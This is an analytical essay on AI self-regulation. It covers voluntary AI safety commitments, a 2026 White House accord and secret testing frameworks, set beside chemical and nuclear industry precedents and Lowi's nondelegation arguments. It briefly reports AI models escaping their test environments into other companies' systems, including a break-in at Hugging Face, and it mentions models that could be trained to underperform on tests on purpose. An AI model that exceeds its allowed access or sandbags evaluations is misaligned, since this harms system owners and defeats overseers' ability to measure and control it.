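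| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Have insiders, an outside auditor and a board committee check its safety controls | No rule |

Some of the eight commitments of 2023 were much more specific than others. Companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and an outsider can check whether they have done so. They also promised to build AI that would help with society's greatest challenges, which almost any company could claim to be doing already. The commitments were to last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force.

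The Seoul commitments went furthest. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a framework setting out the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, though the text encouraged it to take advice from its home government.

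The June 2026 order made a narrower request, asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, mainly to learn how well the models could hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier draft had allowed a much longer review. The final order expressly ruled out treating the scheme as a licence required to release a model.

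The accord of 29 September came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other companies' systems. Trump signed it at the White House with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the commitment's text. Under that text, companies should monitor what their models can do, especially in hacking and in work on biological and chemical weapons, and ensure they do not break into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and an external auditor should each check that these controls work, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the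 company fixes any problems.

The accord improves on the earlier texts mainly through these layers of checking. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff could have been useful at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, the company ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

But the auditor has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to escape a test, an auditor who finds that it catches half would have to report that it works as intended. The accord doesn't specify how many attempts the monitoring should catch, or what result should stop a release. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*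 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). On 8 November, ABC News reported that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

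### A framework the public cannot read

Trump posted the accord on his social media site the evening he signed it. Officials finished the testing framework by the August deadline and showed it to companies at the White House on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the government's review, a developer would restrict its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

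The order classifies the hacking tests and the ability level at which a model counts as covered. There is a good reason for this, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to do well on the tests or underperform on purpose. However, the framework is also supposed to set out how the government will protect a company's trade secrets and which "trusted partners" will get early access. It's hard to see how publishing the confidentiality terms would help an attacker. The order didn't classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

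Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, who wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the world's most important technology. A secret framework doesn't work even as a promise, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept it.

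Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported a more practical complaint from smaller developers, who were unhappy about the secrecy. Three leading companies had seen a draft and could plan around it, while companies that officials had not invited could not find out whether their next models would be covered. There is little evidence so far of the barrier to entry that Stigler's theory would suggest, because Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many less advanced models. The delay of up to 30 days would then fall on the leading companies, whose most likely advantage is some say over the terms.

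Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed the June order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The wider release followed on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

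The think tank is progressive and strongly opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its main point. A company that had watched the government take a rival's product off the market would think carefully before refusing a request, and Altman's comment suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to refuse this one. The models' hacking ability may still have justified the export controls, as the think tank accepts. It objects that the president can decide such cases without a published standard. It imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but the public might not find out if the list is unpublished.

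### How well companies kept their earlier promises

The most thorough check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It breaks the eight commitments into specific criteria and gives each of the 16 companies credit for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

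The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero because it chose not to disclose its security measures. The study can't show that 11 companies broke their word, but it does show that the public couldn't tell whether they had kept it. It also can't show how much the promises changed company behavior, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. To measure that, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, as economists later did for chemical plants.

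The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a framework by a set date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks in 2025. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

Disputes about the other commitments were over definitions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its commitments. Google said it was meeting them, since it had labelled the early version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report and said it was not a frontier model. Either company may have been right, because the commitments did not define their key terms or appoint anyone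 to settle disputes.

There is also some evidence that AI companies show restraint. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. No law required this, and the delay gave competitors time. OpenAI was being sued over a recent, damaging security incident, so fear of another incident may have influenced the decision more than any promise did. Still, a company that sometimes holds back a valuable product isn't treating safety only as publicity.

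### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise of any large developer when it pledged, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to report regularly to the public on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals. It would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

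Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while others carried on would help nobody. The company reasoned that if the most careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also argued that tests had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the security it had once planned to require, at least without government help.

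Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the promised reports but worried that danger could now increase gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. A fixed threshold is most useful when competition pushes a company to justify continuing, and Anthropic removed its threshold under that kind of pressure. The company also decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that it should have paused.

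Kaplan's argument is strong against a promise by one company but much weaker against a statute, which would also bind that company's American rivals, though not developers in China. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was consistent with that promise.

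### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries also promised to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. In those years the industry association did not require outside inspection or expel members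 for poor performance, so a heavily polluting firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up.

Members may have differed from other firms in unmeasured ways, but when the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this, they still found that participating plants polluted more than comparable ones. They also found that participation considerably reduced accidents. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, self-regulation works best where a company's failures would harm the company itself.

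Nuclear operators had more to fear from one another's mistakes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities took this seriously because another accident anywhere might have closed the whole industry. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay compensation if an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's insurance.

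A bad grade from INPO could hurt a company, because INPO revealed the grades to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting and the industry's mutual insurer considered them when setting premiums. Even so, INPO sometimes needed help from the government. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that the company's management was to blame, and the top two executives soon left.

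Most observers consider INPO a success, because emergency shutdowns and other safety problems fell sharply over the next two decades. The commission was tightening its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

A simple calculation shows why the two schemes turned out differently. Suppose a safety test would delay a product and cost a company $300 million, while being caught skipping the test would cost it $1 billion. If outsiders would notice a skipped test one time in ten, skipping it costs $100 million on average, so the company saves money by breaking its promise. If inspectors would notice nine times in ten, skipping it costs $900 million on average, and running the test is cheaper. INPO's inspections made discovery more likely, while the insurer and the commission made it more expensive. In its first decade, Responsible Care did little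 to make discovery more likely or more expensive.

AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a disaster caused by one developer could bring strict laws for all of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could in time produce something like INPO. But no federal regulator can shut down a model for failing an inspection under the accord, and CAISSI tests models only by agreement. The developers also have no common insurance pool, and each faces its own lawsuits, such as the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

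AI developers also compete more directly than electric utilities did in the 1980s. Most utilities had local monopolies, so a manager could help another utility's plant without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an inspector borrowed from one could learn valuable secrets at the other. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need inspectors who work for none of the developers, so it would lose some of the expertise that made peer review effective.

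### Who can hold a company to its word

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 comes closest to a rule by Lowi's first test, which is why METR could count the companies that had kept it. Outsiders have nothing to measure in "robust internal controls", the central phrase of the September accord. The companies decide what the phrase means through their policies and their choice of what an auditor should look for.

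The people a weak promise is most likely to harm had no part in the negotiations. They include owners of systems that an AI agent might break into and potential victims of weapons made with a model's help. But company representatives had lunch with the president. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This is evidence of access, but showing that it bought the accord's weak wording would require explaining why Trump, who had already opposed new AI rules, would otherwise have demanded more.

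A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false public claim about safety testing might qualify. This works best for specific promises, because a company can hardly deceive anyone about controls it never described. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Courts also can't easily review an arrangement that doesn't require anyone to do anything.

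### Promises that become law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that they often serve as first drafts of laws. Companies and officials find out what is practical, and a legislature can then make the useful parts compulsory. The 2023 commitments anticipated that regulation would replace them, and the September accord, which Mark Zuckerberg called "a start", says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

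AI companies first published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it. This fixes the worst weakness of a voluntary commitment, because the state can punish a company that ignores its own framework. It also gives the company a reason to word its framework cautiously, so that it is hard to violate. Whether that matters depends on how much of the framework's content the legislature specifies.

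Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the September accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Companies do need that room while the methods are changing, and a statute that specified today's tests might soon require the wrong ones. But Congress could turn the accord into very different laws. It could set a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, and let auditors check compliance. Or it could give legal force to whatever standards the six companies agree on at their meetings. Smaller competitors would then be bound by rules that others in their industry had written, much as the Schechter brothers were under the poultry code.

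## Lowi's remedy of clear legal rules, and its critics

If Congress turns the AI companies' promises into law, it will have to decide how much of that law to write itself. Lowi thought legislators should write the rules that people must obey and leave officials to apply them. In a passage that Wilson quoted in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*, Lowi proposed what he called juridical democracy, in which the federal government would act only where Congress could write "a clear and authoritative rule of law", pass it democratically and have it applied without exceptions.

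Taken literally, the passage would stop the government from acting on any danger for which nobody could write a rule. Wilson compared Lowi to Albert Dicey, a British jurist who opposed administrative law because he thought it would let the welfare state grow. But Wilson found no sign that Lowi disliked the welfare state, and Lowi had praised the Social Security Act.

### Courts, agencies and expiry dates

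As one of the three main parts of his programme, Lowi asked the Supreme Court to revive the Schechter rule of 1935 and strike down any delegation "not accompanied by clear standards of implementation". He wanted to stop Congress from taking credit for a goal while leaving the hard choices to private bargaining.

Early in Barack Obama's presidency, Lowi used the 2008 bank rescue as his example in a letter to *The Ripon Forum*, a Republican magazine. Congress had let the Treasury secretary spend hundreds of billions of dollars with, in Lowi's view, no guidelines. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but it soon bought shares in banks instead and later lent to carmakers. "These guys aren't socialists," Lowi wrote of the politicians responsible. "They're interest-group liberals." He thought a court could say that such a law was impossible to implement because it contained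 no guidelines. That reasoning is weak, because officials did implement the bank rescue, and Lowi's own complaint was that they can act without a standard.

Where Congress had left discretion, Lowi wanted agencies to turn it into general rules early, to prevent years of separate settlements and give Congress a definite text to correct. American law mostly doesn't require this. Since 1947 the Supreme Court has let agencies choose between making rules and developing policy case by case, and the National Labor Relations Board has made most of its policy by deciding individual disputes. An agency that writes its rule in its first year may know too little to write a good one, but it can amend the rule later, and everyone affected knows the rule in the meantime.

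Lowi also wanted statutes to expire. His "tenure of statutes" act, first proposed in 1969, would have made Congress revise each law after about ten years, using what the agency had learned. Common Cause, a campaigning group, renamed the idea "sunset legislation" and popularized it in the 1970s. Lowi complained that the reformers then treated it as a way to shrink government, when he had wanted better drafting.

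Expiry dates are already common in American law. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, studied 257 major federal laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that half of them put a time limit on some delegated power. Lowi was still complaining about unclear statutes in 2009, which suggests that deadlines alone don't produce clear ones. Congress can renew an old text unchanged, and the groups that benefit from it have the most reason to ask Congress to do so.

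The case for expiry has still grown stronger as statutes have aged. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an article by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker on the problem of time, which arises when agencies apply old, broad powers to matters the legislators who granted them never considered. Pierce replied with an article on Congress's lack of capacity. If he is right, a compulsory expiry date would end some useful programmes simply because Congress failed to act.

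### Telling a rule from a goal

A court that revived the Schechter rule would need a way to decide which statutes were too vague. At a 1980s law review symposium to which Lowi also contributed, Richard Stewart and Pierce argued that no workable test existed, so judges would end up making the policy. Schoenbrod (1986), in *Separation of Powers and the Powers That Be*, proposed a test that would let Congress pass "rules statutes" but not "goals statutes". Under this test, a ban on emitting more than a stated number of pounds of a pollutant is a rule, while a ban on emitting more than an agency thinks reasonable, considering the economy and the environment, looks like a rule but isn't one.

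Schoenbrod did not think a rule had to contain a number or settle every case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, and courts have argued about the details ever since, but most employers can usually tell what it forbids. Judges who interpret the act must also follow the priorities Congress wrote into it. Under a goals statute for air pollution, by contrast, an agency might let a factory double its emissions or make it eliminate them, and the owner could not tell from the text which it would do.

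This test works well for extreme cases but is less reliable for those in between, because Schoenbrod accepted that even the word "reasonable" can state a rule where people share settled customs about the conduct in question. Judges would have to decide whether such customs existed. Courts had ruled on railway rates for generations, but AI developers have been testing their models for dangerous abilities for only a few years, so "reasonable" would give them far less guidance.

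Judges also might not do better than the people they overruled. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, pointed out that organised groups can use the courts too. They can afford to bring more cases and choose the best ones. Making laws harder to change may even help them, since a well-funded group can pay the extra cost of trying again and the general public usually can't.

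This is a good reply to people who want stricter review because industry wins too often. It has less force against Lowi, who objected to the lack of a rule regardless of who won. But it does mean that a revived doctrine would give well-organised industries a new way to attack laws that restrain them, much as the Schechter brothers used the original doctrine to defend their business.

### Can Congress write the rules?

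Wilson held that American institutions produce vague laws for reasons that no legal doctrine can remove. A bill needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature. Members who want different things can often agree only on words that each of them reads differently. If a court struck down the compromise, they would still disagree, and Congress might pass nothing. *Politics Beyond The End of Liberalism* (1990) generally admired Lowi's book but called it occasionally "utopian" and noted that some scholars think discretion is inevitable.

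Congress's actions after 1935 are some evidence against this. The codes that the Supreme Court struck down had set wages and hours industry by industry. In 1938 Congress replaced those rules with a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a standard working week of 44 hours, both written into the statute. So the loss of a vague law can lead to a clear one, though in this case it took three years and the new act left out farm and domestic workers.

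Stewart had made a different objection in a 1975 article on American administrative law. He argued that precise rules are not possible for some subjects, especially when a government is regulating a field for the first time and has to experiment. He added that in a volatile field such as wage and price control, conditions change too often for any detailed policy to stay right for long. AI is both new to regulation and volatile.

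Stewart himself later supplied part of an answer for air pollution. Schoenbrod (2021) recalls setting out to argue that Congress should write the limits itself. He could see how to do it for cars and leaded petrol, but not for factories, whose costs of cutting emissions varied enormously. Then he read a 1981 article in which Stewart showed how market methods could solve the problem. A legislature can cap the total emissions from all factories and let them trade permits. Factories that can cut emissions cheaply will cut more and sell permits to the rest, so Congress doesn't need to know any factory's costs.

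Congress did this for sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990. It capped the total at roughly 9 million tons a year and listed in the statute how many tons individual plants could emit in the first phase. It also gave plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio 200,000 extra tons a year to share, a favour written openly into the law. The method works because a ton of sulphur dioxide from one chimney is much like a ton from another. The danger from AI models has no comparable unit and can't be added up across models.

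The speed of AI development makes precise drafting even harder. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold like the EU AI Act's for training computation will over time miss some of the models it was meant to cover. A rule that forbids a result should last longer than one that names a technique, just as a law against murder doesn't need updating for each new weapon. But somebody still has to decide how to test for the result, and those tests quickly become outdated.

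Schoenbrod would have agencies draft new rules for Congress to vote on. This would keep legislators responsible for the rules without requiring them to understand the engineering. It would also require them to vote promptly and often, which they have not done on AI so far.

### Would clearer laws be more democratic?

Lowi assumed that voters lose control when legislators delegate. Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, argued that delegation can make government more responsive to voters. A president who wins an election on a new programme can change how agencies use their discretion within months, whereas changing detailed statutes might take longer than a presidential term. Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) similarly argues that rulemaking combines the civil service's expertise with the president's accountability. It adds that the constitutional objection always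 comes from people who would rather have no regulation. Lowi and Schoenbrod are counterexamples, since Lowi wanted clear legal rules and Schoenbrod wanted Congress to restrict lead in petrol.

Lowi answered that presidents are wrong to value broad delegations as a source of power, because each new power leads the public to expect more than any president can deliver, so every president fails. He wrote a book about this, *The Personal President*, published in the same year as Mashaw's article.

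Mashaw's argument is persuasive for large changes of direction, such as a new administration's decision to enforce environmental law more or less strictly, but less so for particular decisions. The White House was flexible when it dropped its request to keep new models from British testers, but voters had not been offered a choice about either making the request or dropping it. A single vote for president covers everything the executive branch does, which is the difficulty Stigler saw in voting on oil quotas.

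### Scrubbers and eastern coal

Mashaw also thought agencies were less open to interest groups than legislatures. Elhauge notes that other scholars thought the reverse. The history of one clause in the Clean Air Act supports Mashaw more than Lowi.

In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for new power stations, based on the best proven system of reducing emissions. The next year the agency chose a limit of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A power station could meet this limit by burning high-sulphur coal from the East and cleaning the smoke with a scrubber, an expensive device that was then unreliable, or by burning low-sulphur coal from the West with little or no cleaning. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana began to import western coal.

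The Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act* summarises a 1980 article by the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler that described what happened next. Eastern coal producers and the miners' union wanted to stop the imports. Environmentalists wanted scrubbers everywhere, partly to keep the West's air clean. The two groups lobbied Congress together, and in 1977 Congress amended the act to require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, and added a provision to protect "locally available coal".

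Suppose eastern coal releases 6 pounds of sulphur dioxide untreated, western coal releases 1 pound, and every plant must remove 80 per cent. A plant burning eastern coal then releases 1.2 pounds and one burning western coal releases 0.2. Both comply, although the first pollutes six times as much. Since a midwestern utility must now buy a scrubber whichever coal it burns, it may as well buy the cheaper coal from nearby. A later article from the Cato Institute says the amendment eliminated the incentive to import western coal, and Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls the amendment an "only thinly veiled attempt" to protect high-sulphur producers.

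Ackerman and Hassler probably overstated the environmental damage. Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former one, pointed out in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that the original article mostly attacked a 1978 proposal that would have required every plant to remove about 90 per cent of the sulphur. The agency's final rule of 1979 let plants with low-sulphur coal remove less, which allowed them to use a cheaper kind of scrubber. The agency projected that national emissions from the affected sources in 1995 would be 14 per cent lower than under the 1971 limit, and that they would fall in the Midwest too. These were the agency's own figures, and Smith had managed one of its studies, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981 against challenges from utilities that found it too strict and environmentalists who found it too lax.

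This is awkward for Lowi. The agency had promptly written a numerical limit under a loose statute, and that limit applied to every new plant and favoured no region. Congress then replaced it with a percentage requirement that favoured one group of producers, and the agency used its remaining discretion to soften the effect. Congress removed the requirement in 1990, when it created the trading system.

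Lowi could fairly reply that the law could have stated the favour more clearly. The coalition never asked Congress to vote on an explicit requirement that every plant install a scrubber. It settled for ambiguous wording in the bill, while congressional staff filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal. Ackerman and Hassler warned that such reports can give legal weight to ideas that would lose a straight vote. A court that ignored the report would have made this tactic harder.

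They also concluded that Congress should set the ends an agency must reach and let it choose the means. A limit on pounds of sulphur dioxide lets coal producers compete to meet it most cheaply, whereas a required percentage reduction decides much of that competition in advance.

### When legislatures choose to be precise

The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 is an even clearer warning. Congress set thousands of import duties in the statute. Epstein and O'Halloran quote two legal scholars as saying that the affected industries "had a field day writing the statute". In 1934 Congress let the president lower tariffs through agreements with other countries, which made it harder for each industry to get its own duty from a friendly committee.

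The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran thought legislators decide how much to delegate in much the same way a company decides whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details of a law takes time and expertise, but if legislators delegate them, someone else may choose a policy they dislike. To test this, Epstein and O'Halloran calculated the share of each law's main provisions that gave the executive discretion. They then reduced that share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, required hearings and rights of appeal. A law with 40 provisions, 10 of which delegated power, and 7 kinds of constraint would score 0.25 × (1 − 7/14), or 12.5 per cent.

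The average score was 18 per cent. Twenty-five laws gave the executive no discretion, and only nine scored above 50 per cent. Discretion was highest in the 1960s, when Lowi was writing his book, and later fell because Congress attached more constraints. These results count against the idea that Congress delegates power wholesale. But the score gives every provision equal weight, so a law with 39 trivial details and one sentence that gives an agency control of an industry would score very low. It also doesn't measure whether the delegated powers came with a clear standard, which was Lowi's main concern.

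Congress wrote detailed laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, and delegated the most authority on defence, health and the environment. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that tax law is detailed because special tax breaks are politically valuable and legislators want to hand them out themselves. If they are right, some of the most precise American statutes are precise because they contain so many favours. Social Security and the minimum wage are more encouraging examples of detailed law, and millions of voters watch both.

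Congress also delegated more on complicated subjects, and about 4 percentage points less when the president's party did not control both houses. Their example is airline safety, which legislators would gladly delegate because it needs expertise and brings politicians little credit when nothing goes wrong but a lot of blame after a crash. AI safety looks much the same, so the theory predicts a broad mandate.

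The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan compared the detail of laws in American states and parliamentary democracies, measured by length, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). Legislatures wrote longer laws when they distrusted the executive and, in the American states, when they also had the professional resources. Length is a rough measure, since a long law can be vague. But the finding about resources matters for Lowi's programme because courts that strike down vague laws can't give legislators the staff to write better ones.

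### What the Supreme Court now requires

Lowi's remedy has mostly failed in the courts. Courts apply a test from 1928, when the Supreme Court held that Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle". The Federalist Society's *Revitalizing the Nondelegation Doctrine* criticizes statutes that require only that an agency act in the public interest, a requirement that "would seem to apply without Congress ...". In 2000 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein joked that the nondelegation doctrine had enjoyed one good year and 211 bad ones. The Court has not used the doctrine to strike down a grant of power to a federal agency since 1935.

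Antonin Scalia's career shows how hard the nondelegation doctrine is to use. As a professor in 1980, he wrote that it was "worth hewing from the ice". As a justice in 2001, he wrote the Court's opinion upholding the EPA's power to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The same opinion rejected the idea that an agency could cure a statute that lacks a standard by adopting one of its own. The early rulemaking Lowi proposed may improve how an agency behaves, but it therefore can't make an unconstitutional delegation lawful.

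A revival of the nondelegation doctrine seemed likely after *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a new register of sex offenders would apply to people convicted before the law existed, perhaps half a million people. Four justices voted to uphold this, reading the statute as requiring registration as soon as it was feasible. Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wished to. Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two other justices, wanted Congress to make the policy decisions itself and leave only details and fact-finding to officials.

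In *Delegation of Powers*, Epstein (2021) counted five justices who seemed ready to re-examine the doctrine. Hickman (2021) thought predictions of an upheaval were overblown, because broad delegations are deeply embedded in American law. She has been right so far. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices kept the old test and upheld the telephone subsidy charge, with Gorsuch, Alito and Clarence Thomas dissenting.

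The Court has been much stricter about who interprets a statute. From 1984, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that requirement, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They must still respect discretion that a statute clearly gives an agency, for example by letting it decide what is "appropriate", but they decide the limits of that discretion.

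In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Three of the six relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The other three thought ordinary interpretation of the law was enough.

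Lowi would have welcomed the result of these cases, but it is only part of what he wanted. The cases push Congress to say clearly which powers it is granting, but do not require it to say how officials should use them. *Loper Bright* also transfers some decisions from agencies to judges, whereas Lowi wanted to return them to legislators. In his letter, he said that bad legislation had created a new subdivision of the law schools, statutory interpretation, and the Court has since increased the need for it.

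### An agency told to make AI safe

Suppose Congress told an agency to set whatever standards for advanced AI models are "requisite to protect public safety". A court would almost certainly find an intelligible principle in that phrase, since it closely resembles the phrase Scalia approved. The agency could then decide how much risk was too much, and the Constitution would not require Congress to set a numerical limit.

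The agency would be more likely to lose in court over the limits of its power. If it applied its standards to a small company that had adapted someone else's model, a judge would decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the adapted model counted as an "advanced AI model". If it claimed that a power to set standards included a power to license every developer, it would probably need a clearer statute. An existing agency that tried to regulate AI under a law from the 1970s would face a stronger version of the same objection. A careful drafter would therefore define which models the law covers and list each of the agency's powers, even if the standard itself stayed vague.

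Using private experts would also be lawful within limits. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's estimates of how much money the subsidies would need, because the company only advised and the commission made the decision. An AI agency could probably ask an independent evaluator to test models and recommend a result, provided officials were free to reject the recommendation. But the constitutional test may not require officials to review recommendations closely, and an agency with few engineers might approve nearly all of them.

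None of this restricts CAISSI's present work, which rests on agreements.

### One duty, drafted twice

Imagine that Congress wants to prevent AI models from helping people to make biological weapons. A broad version of the duty might read: *A developer shall take reasonable care that its models do not materially help anyone to cause mass casualties.* A fixed version might read: *A developer shall have an independent evaluator set each new model the 200 laboratory tasks in Schedule 1, and shall not release a model that completes more than 40.*

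The broad duty covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and a developer can't satisfy it by passing one test. But the duty could fail because nobody knows what care is reasonable. If the five largest developers each test for a week, a week may start to look reasonable because everyone does it. Courts don't have to accept common practice as reasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry had none. But that court acted after the barges had sunk, and damages awarded after a mass poisoning would come too late for the victims and might exceed what the company could pay.

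An agency could enforce the duty before release, but it would then have to decide what the duty required of each company. It might accept two weeks of testing from one developer and demand six from another. A large company could afford to negotiate for months, while a small one might give up a harmless product because its lawyers couldn't promise it was legal.

The fixed rule avoids those negotiations, and an outsider with the test results could tell whether a company had obeyed. Its most obvious weakness is that the tasks may be the wrong ones. A model that completes only 30 of them could still supply the one step that an attacker could not manage alone. Another might complete 45 because it is good at the ordinary laboratory work that vaccine researchers need, and the law would keep those researchers from using it. Publishing the tasks would also let developers train a model to fail them,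 but the public can't judge the rule without seeing them.

Small gaps in the drafting would matter too. Schedule 1 doesn't say how often a developer may take the test. Suppose a model has a 22 per cent chance of completing each task, so that it averages 44 and ought to fail. By chance, it would complete 40 or fewer, and so pass, in about 28 per cent of test runs. If the developer can take the test five times and submit the best result, the model has roughly an 80 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.72⁵).

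The companies would also take a close interest in Schedule 1. A developer that already used most of the 200 tasks would know before the vote that its next model could pass, and might sincerely recommend the tasks as the best available. Its competitors could at least read the list and object. But if the tasks later proved useless, only Congress could replace them, and Congress took 13 years to repeal the scrubber requirement.

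## How current AI bills divide power between statute, agency and evaluator

American laws and bills on advanced AI mostly require developers to write down how they will handle dangerous models, but differ over who judges whether the plan is good enough. No American legislature has yet written a list of required tests for AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of advanced models. By early December 2026, several rival proposals were also circulating in Congress, including one that Anthropic wrote.

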